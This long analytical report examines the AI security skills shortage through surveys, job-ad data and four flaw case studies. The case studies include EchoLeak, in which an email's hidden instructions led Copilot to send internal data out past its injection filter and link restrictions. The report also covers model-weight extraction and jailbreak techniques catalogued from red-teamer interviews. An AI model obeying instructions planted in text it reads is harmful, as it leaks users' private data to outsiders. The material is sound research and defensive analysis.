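The top two answers are mainly about using AI. ISC2 seems to have calculated these percentages only among people who named AI as a need. If so, the 35% who chose defending models would be about 14% of the whole sample. Some of these respondents may have wanted people who can set up filters and permissions, which is different work from finding a new flaw.

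Hiring managers were less interested in AI skills than other professionals supposed. Among hiring managers, 27% said they were prioritising AI skills and 29% chose cloud security, while 44% of other professionals thought AI skills were in demand. When ISC2 combined technical and nontechnical skills in one list, the hiring managers' top five were all nontechnical, with problem solving first.

The sample probably contained few people who look for flaws. ISC2 lists 24 job titles, which cover about three-quarters of the respondents. The list includes security engineers, auditors and managers, but not penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, or vulnerability researchers.

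ISC2 also asked why teams lacked skills, including those unrelated to AI. Thirty per cent of respondents said they could not find people with the skills, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the right people but not afford them. A lack of money was therefore at least as common a reason as a lack of candidates, although ISC2 did not give separate reasons for AI skills.

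In the same survey, 11% of respondents said they had encountered data poisoning in the past year, and 9% said the same of model theft. Only two of the 139 people in Grosse and colleagues' study had described poisoning. Attacks may well have become more common, as companies now use far more AI. But ISC2 published no descriptions of the attacks, and Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that some were not poisoning or theft.

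ISACA's *What's the state of cybersecurity in the coming year?* (2026) presents another survey of security staff, an annual study that combines staffing, operations, AI and threats. ISACA, like ISC2, sells certificates, including one in AI security management. In a smaller ISC2 survey (2026) of 856 professionals, 62% did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational cybersecurity skills, while 26% said it had. This is mildly encouraging for conventional researchers, but it concerns the use of AI as a tool more than the security of AI systems.

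The SANS Institute argues that existing staff need to learn more, starting with AI, and rejects the idea that the main problem is a shortage of people. In its survey of about 1,000 respondents, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills to defend against current threats. SANS sells courses, so it would benefit financially if employers agreed.

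### The workforce gap that ISC2 stopped estimating

For years, ISC2 also published an estimate of the global cybersecurity "workforce gap". It subtracted the number of professionals already working in the field from the number that respondents said their organisations needed.

This method counts the people that teams say they need, whether or not their employers plan to hire them. Suppose a team of six says it needs ten people to do its work properly. The gap is four, even if the company has no open positions and no money to hire. If the company then lays off two of the six and the team still says it needs ten, the gap grows to six.

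In 2024, ISC2's estimate of the number of cybersecurity workers needed rose from 9.5 million to 10.2 million, and the gap between that number and the existing workforce grew by 19%. But ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported that LinkedIn data showed new cybersecurity job postings falling in many countries, including the United States, Singapore and France.

ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025, saying that respondents now considered missing skills more important than missing people. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% to 59% in a year. The share with significant staff shortages fell by two percentage points to 19%, and the share with the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34% (Infosecurity Magazine, *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge*, 2025).

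The old estimate is still cited, although the method behind it is no longer used. In 2026 Cisco, which sells networking and security products, wrote that there were more than 4.8 million "open cybersecurity roles" worldwide. The number appears to be ISC2's estimate of the workforce gap for 2024, which included workers whom no employer had advertised for.

### How much AI goes untested

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and sells security testing, surveyed security leaders about testing AI systems, a task much closer to flaw finding. The survey covered more than 300 leaders in six countries, all at organisations with revenue above $250 million. *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (Williams, 2026) reports that 89% of the organisations lacked comprehensive testing for their AI systems.

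The 89% figure is evidence that testing is incomplete, not that it is rare. Two-thirds of the respondents said they formally tested at least 61% of their AI systems. If both figures describe the same organisations, more than half of the sample tested most of their systems and still counted as lacking comprehensive testing. Smaller companies may do much less testing.

HackerOne also announced a 28-point "AI Security Gap". It seems to have subtracted the share of organisations with that level of testing (two-thirds) from the share that ran more AI systems than a year before (94%). These percentages measure different things, and a company that had added five AI systems and tested all of them would count towards both.

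In the same survey, 84% of respondents reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines attacks with vulnerabilities, so a company whose testers found a flaw before any attacker did would count the same as one that lost its customers' data.

A company may leave a system untested because it has nobody who can test it, because it has given those who can other work, or because it doesn't know the system exists. Hiring more testers would not help in the last case. Only 55% of the respondents said they fully tracked "shadow" AI, meaning tools that employees use without approval.

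### What the job advertisements count

Job advertisements have an advantage over surveys because employers have to decide what to ask for. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), published in August, is the AI Workforce Consortium's analysis of cybersecurity advertisements in the G7 countries. The consortium's eleven member companies include Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed. They have promised to train 130 million people, and several sell AI products, so they have reasons to want a high number.

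The analysis used keywords to identify cybersecurity advertisements on Indeed that required AI skills. These averaged 28.5% of all cybersecurity advertisements between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% in the same months a year earlier. Over the same period, the total number of cybersecurity advertisements grew by 9.5%.

Combining these figures gives a better idea of what changed. The table sets the earlier total at 100.

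| Cybersecurity advertisements | A year earlier | October 2025 to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring AI skills | 14.2 | 31.2 | +120% |
| Not requiring AI skills | 85.8 | 78.3 | −9% |
| All | 100 | 109.5 | +9.5% |

Advertisements requiring AI skills rose by 17, but the total rose by only 9.5, because other advertisements fell. Some of the increase may therefore come from employers adding AI to the descriptions of jobs they would have advertised anyway, such as that of a security analyst who now has to supervise an AI tool.

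The most common job titles were ordinary ones. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Security Engineer made up 18% of all the cybersecurity advertisements, followed by Cybersecurity Engineer or Analyst at 16% and SOC Analyst, who monitors a company's systems for attacks, at 12%.

One part of the analysis separates securing AI from using it. Among advertisements that mentioned AI agents, 42% mentioned the security of AI models and 27% mentioned AI red teaming. The most common skill was automation with the programming language Python, at 55%. So a fair number of employers at least say they want people who can attack AI systems.

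It is hard to say how many employers that is, because the consortium did not say how many advertisements mentioned agents. If all the advertisements that mentioned agents were among the 28.5% that required AI skills, those that also mentioned AI red teaming made up at most about 8% of cybersecurity advertisements, and possibly far less. Red teaming is probably one duty among several in many of these jobs, since an employer can list as many skills as it likes.

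Growth rates are even less informative when the starting number is small. The consortium's 2025 report found that demand for AI security skills in technology advertisements had risen by 298%, according to APMdigest. A rise from 10 advertisements to 40 would give about that percentage, and so would a rise from 10,000 to 40,000. In the 2026 analysis, the fastest-growing title was digital forensics analyst, up 453%. But SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports only about 150 to 200 forensics advertisements that listed AI skills in each half-year.

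The same caution applies to figures that seem to suggest employers are competing for experienced people while ignoring beginners. Advertisements with senior titles grew by 65% and those with junior titles by 5.9%, but they made up only 6.7% and 0.7% of advertisements respectively. The remaining 92.6% had neither kind of title and, by this report's calculation, grew by about 7%. The consortium classified jobs by title because few advertisements state the years of experience required, and it acknowledged that a title is partly a marketing choice.

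An advertisement also doesn't show that an employer is struggling to fill a job, because the data include jobs filled within a week as well as jobs that stay open for a year. Some employers post "ghost jobs", which they don't immediately intend to fill. The consortium tried to account for these in its 2025 report, according to Fierce Network's *New ICT jobs report reflects demand for more AI skills, experience*.

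### What would count as a shortage

Employers often say there is a shortage when they would like more staff than they have. Economists usually reserve the term for cases where, at the pay on offer, employers want to hire more people than are able and willing to take the jobs.

In such a shortage, employers compete for the same few people, so pay should rise faster than in similar occupations. Vacancies should also stay open for a long time, with few qualified people out of work. Some employers may drop requirements or hire beginners and train them.

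For example, suppose companies want to hire 1,000 people to find AI flaws at $150,000 a year, but only 700 qualified people would take the jobs, leaving the companies 300 short. If they raise the pay to $180,000, some conventional security researchers may switch to AI, while some companies decide not to hire another tester. Perhaps 850 people now fill 850 jobs, so there is no longer a shortage, although many companies would still like to pay testers less.

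This adjustment could take years if the skills are hard to learn, and the shortage would be real in the meantime. But if companies kept offering $150,000 and complained that nobody suitable applied, pay would be at least part of the problem.

The economists' test takes employers' demand as given, which is a drawback here. A company that ignores the harm to its customers will want too few testers, and may have no trouble hiring the few it wants. By that test there would be no shortage, even though society would benefit from more testing. The organisations Kumar and colleagues studied in 2020 may have been in roughly this position.

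### Pay, layoffs and beginners

The consortium's report contains one figure on pay, from the labour market data company Lightcast. The median advertised US salary for cybersecurity jobs requiring AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity jobs. SiliconANGLE concluded that employers were paying for the skills they said they couldn't find.

The premium suggests that employers value something about these jobs, but it may not be the AI skills, because the comparison does not adjust for seniority, location or type of work. Suppose senior jobs pay $200,000 and others $140,000, whether or not they involve AI. If 30% of the AI jobs are senior but only 10% of the rest, the average AI job pays $158,000 and the average other job $146,000. The AI jobs then pay 8% more on average, even though no employer pays extra for AI skills.

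The premium was also measured at only one point in time. In a shortage, the pay gap would widen as employers bid against each other, and a single measurement can't show whether that is happening. Surgeons earn more than nurses every year, but that alone doesn't show a shortage of surgeons. The 14.9% figure also covers analysts who use AI tools, not only people who attack AI systems.

Pay across cybersecurity gives little sign that employers are outbidding each other for staff. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no rise in the past year, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and 20% had received more than 10%. Thirty-nine per cent reported hiring freezes at their organisations and 24% reported layoffs in cybersecurity. These conditions would be odd in a field with a severe shortage of people, though a small speciality within it could still have one.

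The slow growth in junior advertisements could support either view. If employers couldn't find experienced people, they might train more beginners, so the slow growth could be evidence against a severe shortage. But training beginners takes experienced staff, who may not have time. AI tools are also taking over some of the routine alert work that beginners used to learn from, as the consortium points out.

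In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders in 30 countries and territories to choose up to three competencies that were hardest to find in entry-level candidates. Hands-on experience with AI agents came first at 49%, followed by technical cybersecurity depth at 48% and human skills such as communication at 45%. Experience with agents could mean having used them rather than having secured them, and many beginners had had little time to gain any.

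In the same survey, 53% of respondents put securing complex autonomous AI systems among the most important entry-level skills for 2030. This is the clearest sign that employers expect to need people who can secure AI, but it is a forecast, and beginners have several years to learn this skill. When Cisco asked about investment over the next two years, 36% chose AI-powered defence and 25% chose people.

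The obvious missing evidence is figures over time on pay for AI red teamers and similar specialists, and on how long their jobs take to fill. Collecting them would require employers and job sites to separate these jobs from others that mention AI. A shared list of tasks, such as the US government's NICE framework, might help them do that.

Even good employment data would leave out part of the supply of AI security researchers. A student who finds a prompt injection in their spare time, or a web security researcher who reports a flaw in an AI company's login page, may never apply for a job in AI security. Nobody can estimate the number of such people from employers' complaints about candidates.

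## What skills it took to find particular flaws

Once a fix is available, people who find a serious flaw often publish an account of how they found it. These accounts probably make the search look tidier than it was, but they are a better guide to the skills involved than job advertisements. The four cases here range from a familiar kind of web flaw in a machine learning tool to an attack that uses the algebra inside a language model.

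### A web flaw in MLflow

Dan McInerney found the MLflow flaw that his employer, Protect AI, publicised in 2023. He had studied psychology and knew little about computers until he was 22, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*. Then he spent eight hours removing the restrictions on his iPod, loved it, and spent about a year learning to hack. He became a penetration tester and, according to the SANS Institute, worked as a professional hacker for a decade before turning to machine learning.

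McInerney's team described their search in Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023). They installed MLflow on their own computer and watched its traffic through an intercepting proxy, a tool web testers routinely use to record, alter and resend a browser's requests. When the researchers clicked a button to register a model, the proxy showed that the browser was also sending the location of the model's files, which did not appear on the screen. They replaced this location with that of a private key, a file that lets its owner log in remotely, but nothing useful seemed to happen.

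Later the researchers noticed an error in the proxy's log from a file-download request that MLflow's documentation did not mention. The documented request had a check against path traversal, a trick for getting out of the permitted folder. The undocumented one looked for a named file in the model's folder, and since the user could choose that folder, an attacker did not need path traversal. The researchers had earlier entered a file where MLflow expected a folder. Once they corrected this, the server sent them the key.

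That showed the server was insecure, because no secure server sends its private key to a stranger. In *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, Constantin reported a severity score of 10, the maximum on the standard CVSS scale. MLflow did not ask for a password by default, and more than 800 MLflow servers were open to the internet. GitLab's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023) warns only users who had not restricted access to their servers in some other way.

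McInerney did not need to know how a model learns, but knowing how companies use MLflow helped him see what an attacker could do next. Many of them keep their models in Amazon's cloud and probably leave the credentials for it on the same server as MLflow. Protect AI's *AIØD* presented the flaw as an "AI Zero Day", although it had little to do with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

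Even an old and well-understood kind of flaw can take several attempts to fix. MLflow's maintainers released a fix within weeks. Protect AI's sequel, also called *Hacking AI* (2023), reports that a huntr user got around the fix four days after the company publicly disclosed the flaw, by writing the forbidden location slightly differently, and that another researcher found a second way around it in April. OSV's *GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5* describes another very similar flaw, which the maintainers fixed in version 2.3.1.

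### A Keras model file that runs commands

Keras is a widely used library for building neural networks, and its users share trained models as files. Some older file formats can contain code, so loading a stranger's model may run code that the stranger wrote. The newer Keras format stores a description of the model as plain data. The loading function also has a "safe mode", on by default, which blocks code embedded in the file.

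*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether formats with such protections are safe. The five researchers, all at the Politecnico di Milano, read through the Keras source code by hand. They found that the description in a model file could name almost any Python function on the victim's computer, including functions that run system commands. Keras would fetch the function, treat it as a layer of the network and call it with inputs that the file also supplied. Safe mode did not prevent this, because the file contained no code of its own and only named functions already on the computer.

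To find this flaw, the researchers had to understand deserialisation, which means turning a stored file back into objects in a program's memory. Deserialisation has long been a source of security flaws in ordinary software. They also had to learn how Keras connects the layers of a network, because the attacker's inputs travel along those connections, but they could learn this from the source code. They did not need to know how to train a good model.

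According to huntr, Mevlüt Akçam, one of its bug hunters, found the same flaw before Google filed the CVE. In *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, Akçam describes following the loading code from one function to the next. At one point the code let Akçam choose a function but not its inputs, which was of no use. The search ended at the code that rebuilds the layers and calls them. As proof, Akçam made a model file that created an empty file on the computer when Keras loaded it. An attacker could have used any other command instead.

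Akçam had picked Keras after huntr set up a programme for flaws in model files. Digregorio and colleagues found that nobody had registered a CVE for the newer format or for safe mode before 2025. At least two parties then found the same flaw at around the same time. It seems more likely that few people had looked for such flaws than that few had the skills to find them, though two finders are not many to generalise from.

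MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), the official record, credits Digregorio and classifies the flaw as code injection, a conventional category. The flaw's severity score is 7.3 ("high") on version 4 of the CVSS scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists that score next to a 9.8 ("critical") on version 3. The lower score reflects an attack that happens on the victim's own machine and requires the victim to load the file.

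The fix restricted the file to functions from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues say it arrived in version 3.9, but MITRE lists only versions before 3.8.0 as affected, so the two sources disagree about whether version 3.8 is vulnerable.

Researchers soon found ways around Keras's safe mode. JFrog's *Keras untrusted model arbitrary file write* (2025) shows how a malicious file could use one of Keras's own functions to download other files to locations the attacker chose. Digregorio and colleagues found a trusted function that could switch safe mode off, and found that Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in its older format. Google's security team closed the report about the older format as infeasible to fix, and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more. The researchers then went to the Keras maintainers, who treated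 the problem as a security flaw and fixed it.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported a way for an outsider to steal that information by sending one email. The employee did not have to click on anything.

The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot might retrieve the email together with internal documents, follow the instructions and put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would try to load the image, which would send the information to the attacker's server.

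Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the group got past each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Way around it | What the finders had to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot had to pick the email out of a full mailbox | A long email that covered many topics employees might ask about | How AI systems search for text by its meaning |
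| A filter looked for prompt injection | Instructions that seemed to address the human reader | Why a filter trained on examples misses unfamiliar ones |
| Copilot removed links to outside websites | A less common way of writing a link | The Markdown text format and the habits of people who write filters |
| The browser loaded images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request | Web security |

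The last two rows are conventional work, and a lot of it by Ravia's account. The group searched Microsoft's list of approved sites for one that would pass on a request. The first they found, in SharePoint, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation, so they kept looking until they found one in Teams that didn't need one.

A web security researcher who knew nothing about language models could have found both weak points but couldn't have made Copilot use them, while someone who was good only at manipulating models might have got Copilot to follow instructions but not stopped it from deleting the link. Ravia had experience in both fields, as a former director of research in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, who had lectured on conventional vulnerability research and on AI.

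Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", and the flaw had a severity score of 9.3, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). There was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install.

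*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that recent changes to Copilot strip the less common links and embedded images out of external text. This removes one way for data to leak, but a model that reads an email may still follow instructions in it, which is presumably why Reddy and Gujral recommend several further layers of defence.

### Extracting part of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth flaw. Its 14 authors worked out secret details of commercial models by asking ordinary-looking questions and doing algebra on the answers, without using a malicious file or email. Nine of them were at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and four at universities. Some had worked on earlier attempts to copy models.

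A language model finishes its calculation by giving a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Just before that, it has boiled the prompt down to a much shorter list of numbers. In symbols:

scores = W × g(p)

Here g(p) is the short list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt p, and W is a fixed table of numbers learned in training. W has *l* rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and *h* columns, one for each number in the short list. In the open LLaMA models, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. OpenAI and Google kept *h* secret for their commercial models.

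The weakness is that the long list of scores contains no more independent information than the short list it came from. For example, a tiny model might have three tokens, *h* = 2, and a W with columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its short lists for three prompts might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3).

- The first prompt gives scores of (1, 0, 1).
- The second gives (0, 1, 1).
- The third gives 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5).

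An outsider who sees only the scores can conclude that *h* is 2, because the third list and every later one are mixtures of the first two. For a real model, the attacker sends several thousand random prompts and counts how many of the answers are independent of each other.

Computers round their numbers, so real answers are never exact mixtures. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for where the contributions suddenly drop to almost zero. For an open model with *h* = 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation also recovers W, but in a different coordinate system from the one the model uses.

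No commercial service the researchers knew of showed the full list of scores. Some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they wanted to see more often. An attacker could give the bonus to a few tokens at a time, moving them into the top few, and then work out their original scores.

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models whose sizes they knew. For five of them, the estimate of *h* was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. They then got OpenAI's permission to attack its models. They extracted the whole final layer of two older models for under $20 and found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200. They estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI confirmed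 the results, and the researchers deleted the data.

The method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) does not use advanced mathematics. In a post with the same title, the researchers suggest that a college course in linear algebra and some knowledge of how language models are built are enough to follow the method. They had thought of it in 2020, but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. The rarer skill was apparently connecting a fact about the inside of a model with two features of the product around it.

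The post classifies the attack as model stealing and mentions no CVE or severity score. After the researchers reported it, Google and OpenAI limited the use of the two features together, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered the bonus feature, so its models were not vulnerable. The method can't recover the rest of a model, because the layers further in also involve steps other than simple multiplication.

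### Attacks that work only some of the time

The flawed MLflow server would send the file to anyone who made the right request. The same attack on an AI assistant can succeed once and fail the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. EchoLeak depended on Copilot retrieving the email and then following the instructions in it, and Ravia gives no figure for how often both happened.

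If a bug hunter tries a prompt injection 20 times and it succeeds three times, the estimated success rate is 15%. With so few tries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 36%. Any true rate in that range would be reasonably consistent with the result.

The company has to reproduce the attack. If each try succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 15%, the chance in ten tries is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the person doing triage stops after three tries, they have a 61% chance of seeing no success, and the company may reject a valid report.

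| True success rate | Chance of a success in 3 tries | Chance of a success in 10 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 59 |
| 15% | 39% | 80% | 19 |
| 36% | 74% | 99% | 7 |

The hunter's report should give the number of tries, including failures, and define what counted as a success. It should also give the model's version, its settings and the date. The calculation assumes the success rate stays the same from one try to the next, and it won't if the company has updated the model in the meantime.

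If a hunter tests 30 wordings and picks the one that did best, part of its success was probably luck, so the hunter should run that wording again and report only the new results. Scientists learn this sort of thing early, but a penetration tester may never have needed it. Flaws that appear only now and then are not entirely new to security people, though, because conventional software has some too, such as those that depend on two events happening at almost the same moment.

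An attack with a low success rate can still do harm. If somebody sends the 15% attack to 1,000 employees who all use the assistant, about 150 of the attempts should succeed. But a 15% success rate is well below the 50% that OpenAI's public safety programme requires for prompt injection.

### Fixes that lower the odds

Testing a fix is harder than reproducing the attack. Suppose the company in the example adds a filter, repeats the attack 20 times and sees no successes. If the attack's true success rate was 15% before the filter, a filter that did nothing would have only a 4% chance of producing this result. If the rate was 5%, the chance would be 36%, and the result would be very weak evidence that the filter works. To be 95% confident that the new rate is below 1%, the company would need to see the attack fail 299 times in a row.

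If the filter cuts the attack success rate from 15% to 3%, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 99 tries instead of 19. That is valuable if each try costs money or risks detection, but it only delays the attacker a little if tries are free and nobody is watching.

The restrictions that OpenAI and Google introduced after the extraction attack were similar, except that they made the attack more expensive instead of lowering its success rate. The MLflow and Keras patches each reliably stopped the request or file that had worked before, which anyone could confirm with a single test, but a related route stayed open until somebody found it.

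The MLflow and Keras maintainers could also identify the faulty code. In EchoLeak, the link filter was faulty because it missed a valid way of writing links, but no programmer had written code to make Copilot follow strangers' instructions. In the extraction case, both features worked as designed, and the secret leaked only when somebody used them together.

If no line of code is wrong, a fix usually means giving something up. OpenAI and Google limited how users could combine features. Reddy and Gujral suggest separating outside emails from internal documents in Copilot, and admit that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information. They also suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to follow commands in it. This depends on the model obeying, so it would probably make attacks succeed less often but not stop them all.

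### Are AI flaws a separate kind of flaw?

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) argued that machine learning systems have ordinary bugs and also a "special type of logical vulnerabilities" that come from the limits of the learning algorithms. They pointed out that existing risk assessment tools treated a file of training data like any other file, although an attacker who changes it can influence the model's decisions. So they worked with security experts to build a separate severity score for attacks on models.

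Ravia argues for finer categories of flaws because they can lead to better defences. Buffer overflows are flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Naming one type, the stack overflow, separately helped people develop a specific protection against it. Ravia hopes for similar progress from the name "LLM scope violation", proposed for cases where untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data. Aim had developed a product to block such violations, which gave it a commercial reason to want a new category.

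The opposing view is that only the broken security property matters, because leaked contracts harm a company just as much whether the thief used an email to Copilot or a file path. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". He considers a system at risk if it has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send data out, criteria that don't mention how models work.

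Even some people who stress the novelty offer support for this view. Ravia compares Copilot to an old Unix feature that lets an ordinary user run a program with higher privileges than their own. Reddy and Gujral compared the steps of EchoLeak with a standard list of risks for language models and with one for ordinary web applications, and almost every step matched a risk on both.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. How urgent a flaw is should depend on which property it breaks, because that determines the damage. People will still disagree about severity, as they did over the Keras flaw, which received two different scores even though it was a conventional flaw. Severity is even harder to judge in the extraction case, because the attackers learned something the companies wanted to keep secret but could not have used it to rebuild the model.

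The mechanism matters more for finding and fixing flaws. Someone who knows about SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command, will quickly grasp prompt injection. Strict rules about the format of the input help against SQL injection, but Reddy and Gujral point out that these don't work reliably for ordinary language. A conventional researcher would therefore recognise the damage in all four cases, but might not know how to cause it in the last two or how to tell whether a fix had worked.

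### How common each kind is

These four cases were chosen for variety, so they cannot show how common each kind of flaw is. The best available evidence on that comes from *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), which collected bug reports from huntr and identified the five most common types of flaw in open-source AI software.

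| Type of flaw | Share of AI flaws |
|---|---|
| Path traversal | 11.3% |
| Improper access control | 7.6% |
| Denial of service (making a system unavailable) | 5.9% |
| Injection of operating system commands | 5.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that others will open) | 4.2% |

All five are conventional, and together they make up about a third of the total. Path traversal, in the top row, is closely related to the MLflow flaw. The 2026 flaw in OpenClaw's use of Docker, which let a logged-in user inject commands, would fit in the fourth row. Ayala and Garcia also found that the flaws differed from those that experts' lists of machine learning risks would suggest.

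The figures come from open-source code, so they exclude hosted products like Copilot and OpenAI's commercial models. They also reflect what huntr's bug hunters knew how to look for, and the categories come from a general list of software weaknesses. People with ordinary web and application security skills can probably find a large share of the flaws in open-source AI software, but hosted assistants may have quite a different mix of flaws.

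Ayala and Garcia report that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% of flaws in other open-source software. They take this as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch. But the AI reports were newer, and path traversal flaws are not usually hard to fix. Maintainers' lack of time would explain the difference at least as well.

### Shared, adapted and new skills

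In the table below, a shared skill is one that conventional security researchers can use on AI systems with little change. An adapted skill takes some extra learning. For example, huntr encourages bug hunters to try an old zip-unpacking flaw on AI models, since many model files are zip files under another name. A new skill is one that conventional security work seldom teaches, though people in other fields may already have it. Which category a skill belongs in is a matter of judgement, and a team can cover all the skills even if no one member has them all.

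| Skill | Case where it mattered | Shared, adapted or new |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting and changing web requests | MLflow | Shared |
| Reading source code to find a missing check | Keras | Shared |
| Getting around filters and lists of approved sites | MLflow patches, EchoLeak | Shared |
| Reporting a flaw privately and helping to test the fix | All four | Shared |
| Finding flaws in how a program loads files | Keras, where the files were models | Adapted |
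| Working out who can make a system act, and with whose permissions | EchoLeak, where the attacker's command was an ordinary email | Adapted |
| Seeing how harmless features combine into a leak | EchoLeak, model extraction | Adapted |
| Writing text that a model will obey and a trained filter will miss | EchoLeak | New |
| Knowing how an AI assistant chooses which documents to read | EchoLeak | New |
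| Using linear algebra and knowledge of a model's structure | Model extraction | New |
| Measuring success rates and testing fixes that only lower them | Any attack whose result varies between runs | New |

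## What practitioners and official skill lists say the work requires

People who attack AI systems disagree about what the work requires, partly because they don't all do the same work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed research papers and recent industry cases, and found it unclear what AI red teaming means or how it relates to red teaming in conventional cybersecurity. Some red teamers try to steal data through an AI product, while others check whether a chatbot will produce hate speech. The skills practitioners name therefore depend a good deal on whom researchers ask.

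### Trial, error and intuition

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each for more names. The group included a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer and somebody who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had PhDs, and two gave high school as their highest education.

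Hardly any company had a formal red team for language models at the time, and the participants had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues used the alchemy comparison to describe an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together and see what happens without knowing why. One participant said much of the skill was "being able to make snap judgments about what techniques will work".

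Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Many of these need only ordinary language. For example, an attacker can ask for forbidden instructions in the form of a poem, or start with a harmless request and ask for slightly more each time. Others require some knowledge of computing, for example to write the request in Base64, which encodes data as plain characters, or to insert the markers that mark the end of a text for a model.

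Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, so persistence meant tolerating many failed prompts more than working for weeks. Most participants also kept no organised record of their prompts and the answers, although many thought they should. This would make it harder to report a security flaw, because they couldn't give the attack's success rate.

Experience with older attacks on models was of limited use. A professional red teamer said a corporate team had begun with an academic framework for attacking models that output a number. When the output became text, the team "went back to square one" and did what people on Twitter were doing.

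These interviews come from a time when simple tricks worked on nearly every model, and one professional could not recall ever failing. Developers were already blocking individual tricks from week to week. The size of OpenAI's 2026 reward for a universal jailbreak suggests that at least some attacks have become much harder. Intuition about the models of 2022 may be of little use now, though the habit of experimenting has probably remained more useful.

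### Seeing the whole system

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. It recommends starting with the damage an attacker could do through a product and working backwards to the weaknesses that would allow it. The same model may be fairly harmless in a creative writing assistant but dangerous in a tool that summarises patients' records.

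In one operation, the testers got the system to reveal some of its internal Python functions by writing prompts in a language that is rare in training data. They then used prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it sent out users' private data. Like EchoLeak, the attack required knowledge of both models and software.

Some of the flaws the team found were in ordinary software rather than in a model. One AI product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, and an attacker could upload a malicious video file that made the server request internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues say discussions of AI security often overlook flaws like this.

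Some testers are asked to look at only part of a system. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. The two who worked for outside firms that test other companies' AI described the job as simulating hackers and finding security bugs in networks and systems. Testers employed by technology companies talked more about judging how a system responds.

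Some in-house work was very narrow. A tester at a social media company monitored a chatbot's comments for an assigned set of keywords, and the team's discussions did not go beyond the list. An outside expert on a government project received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms.

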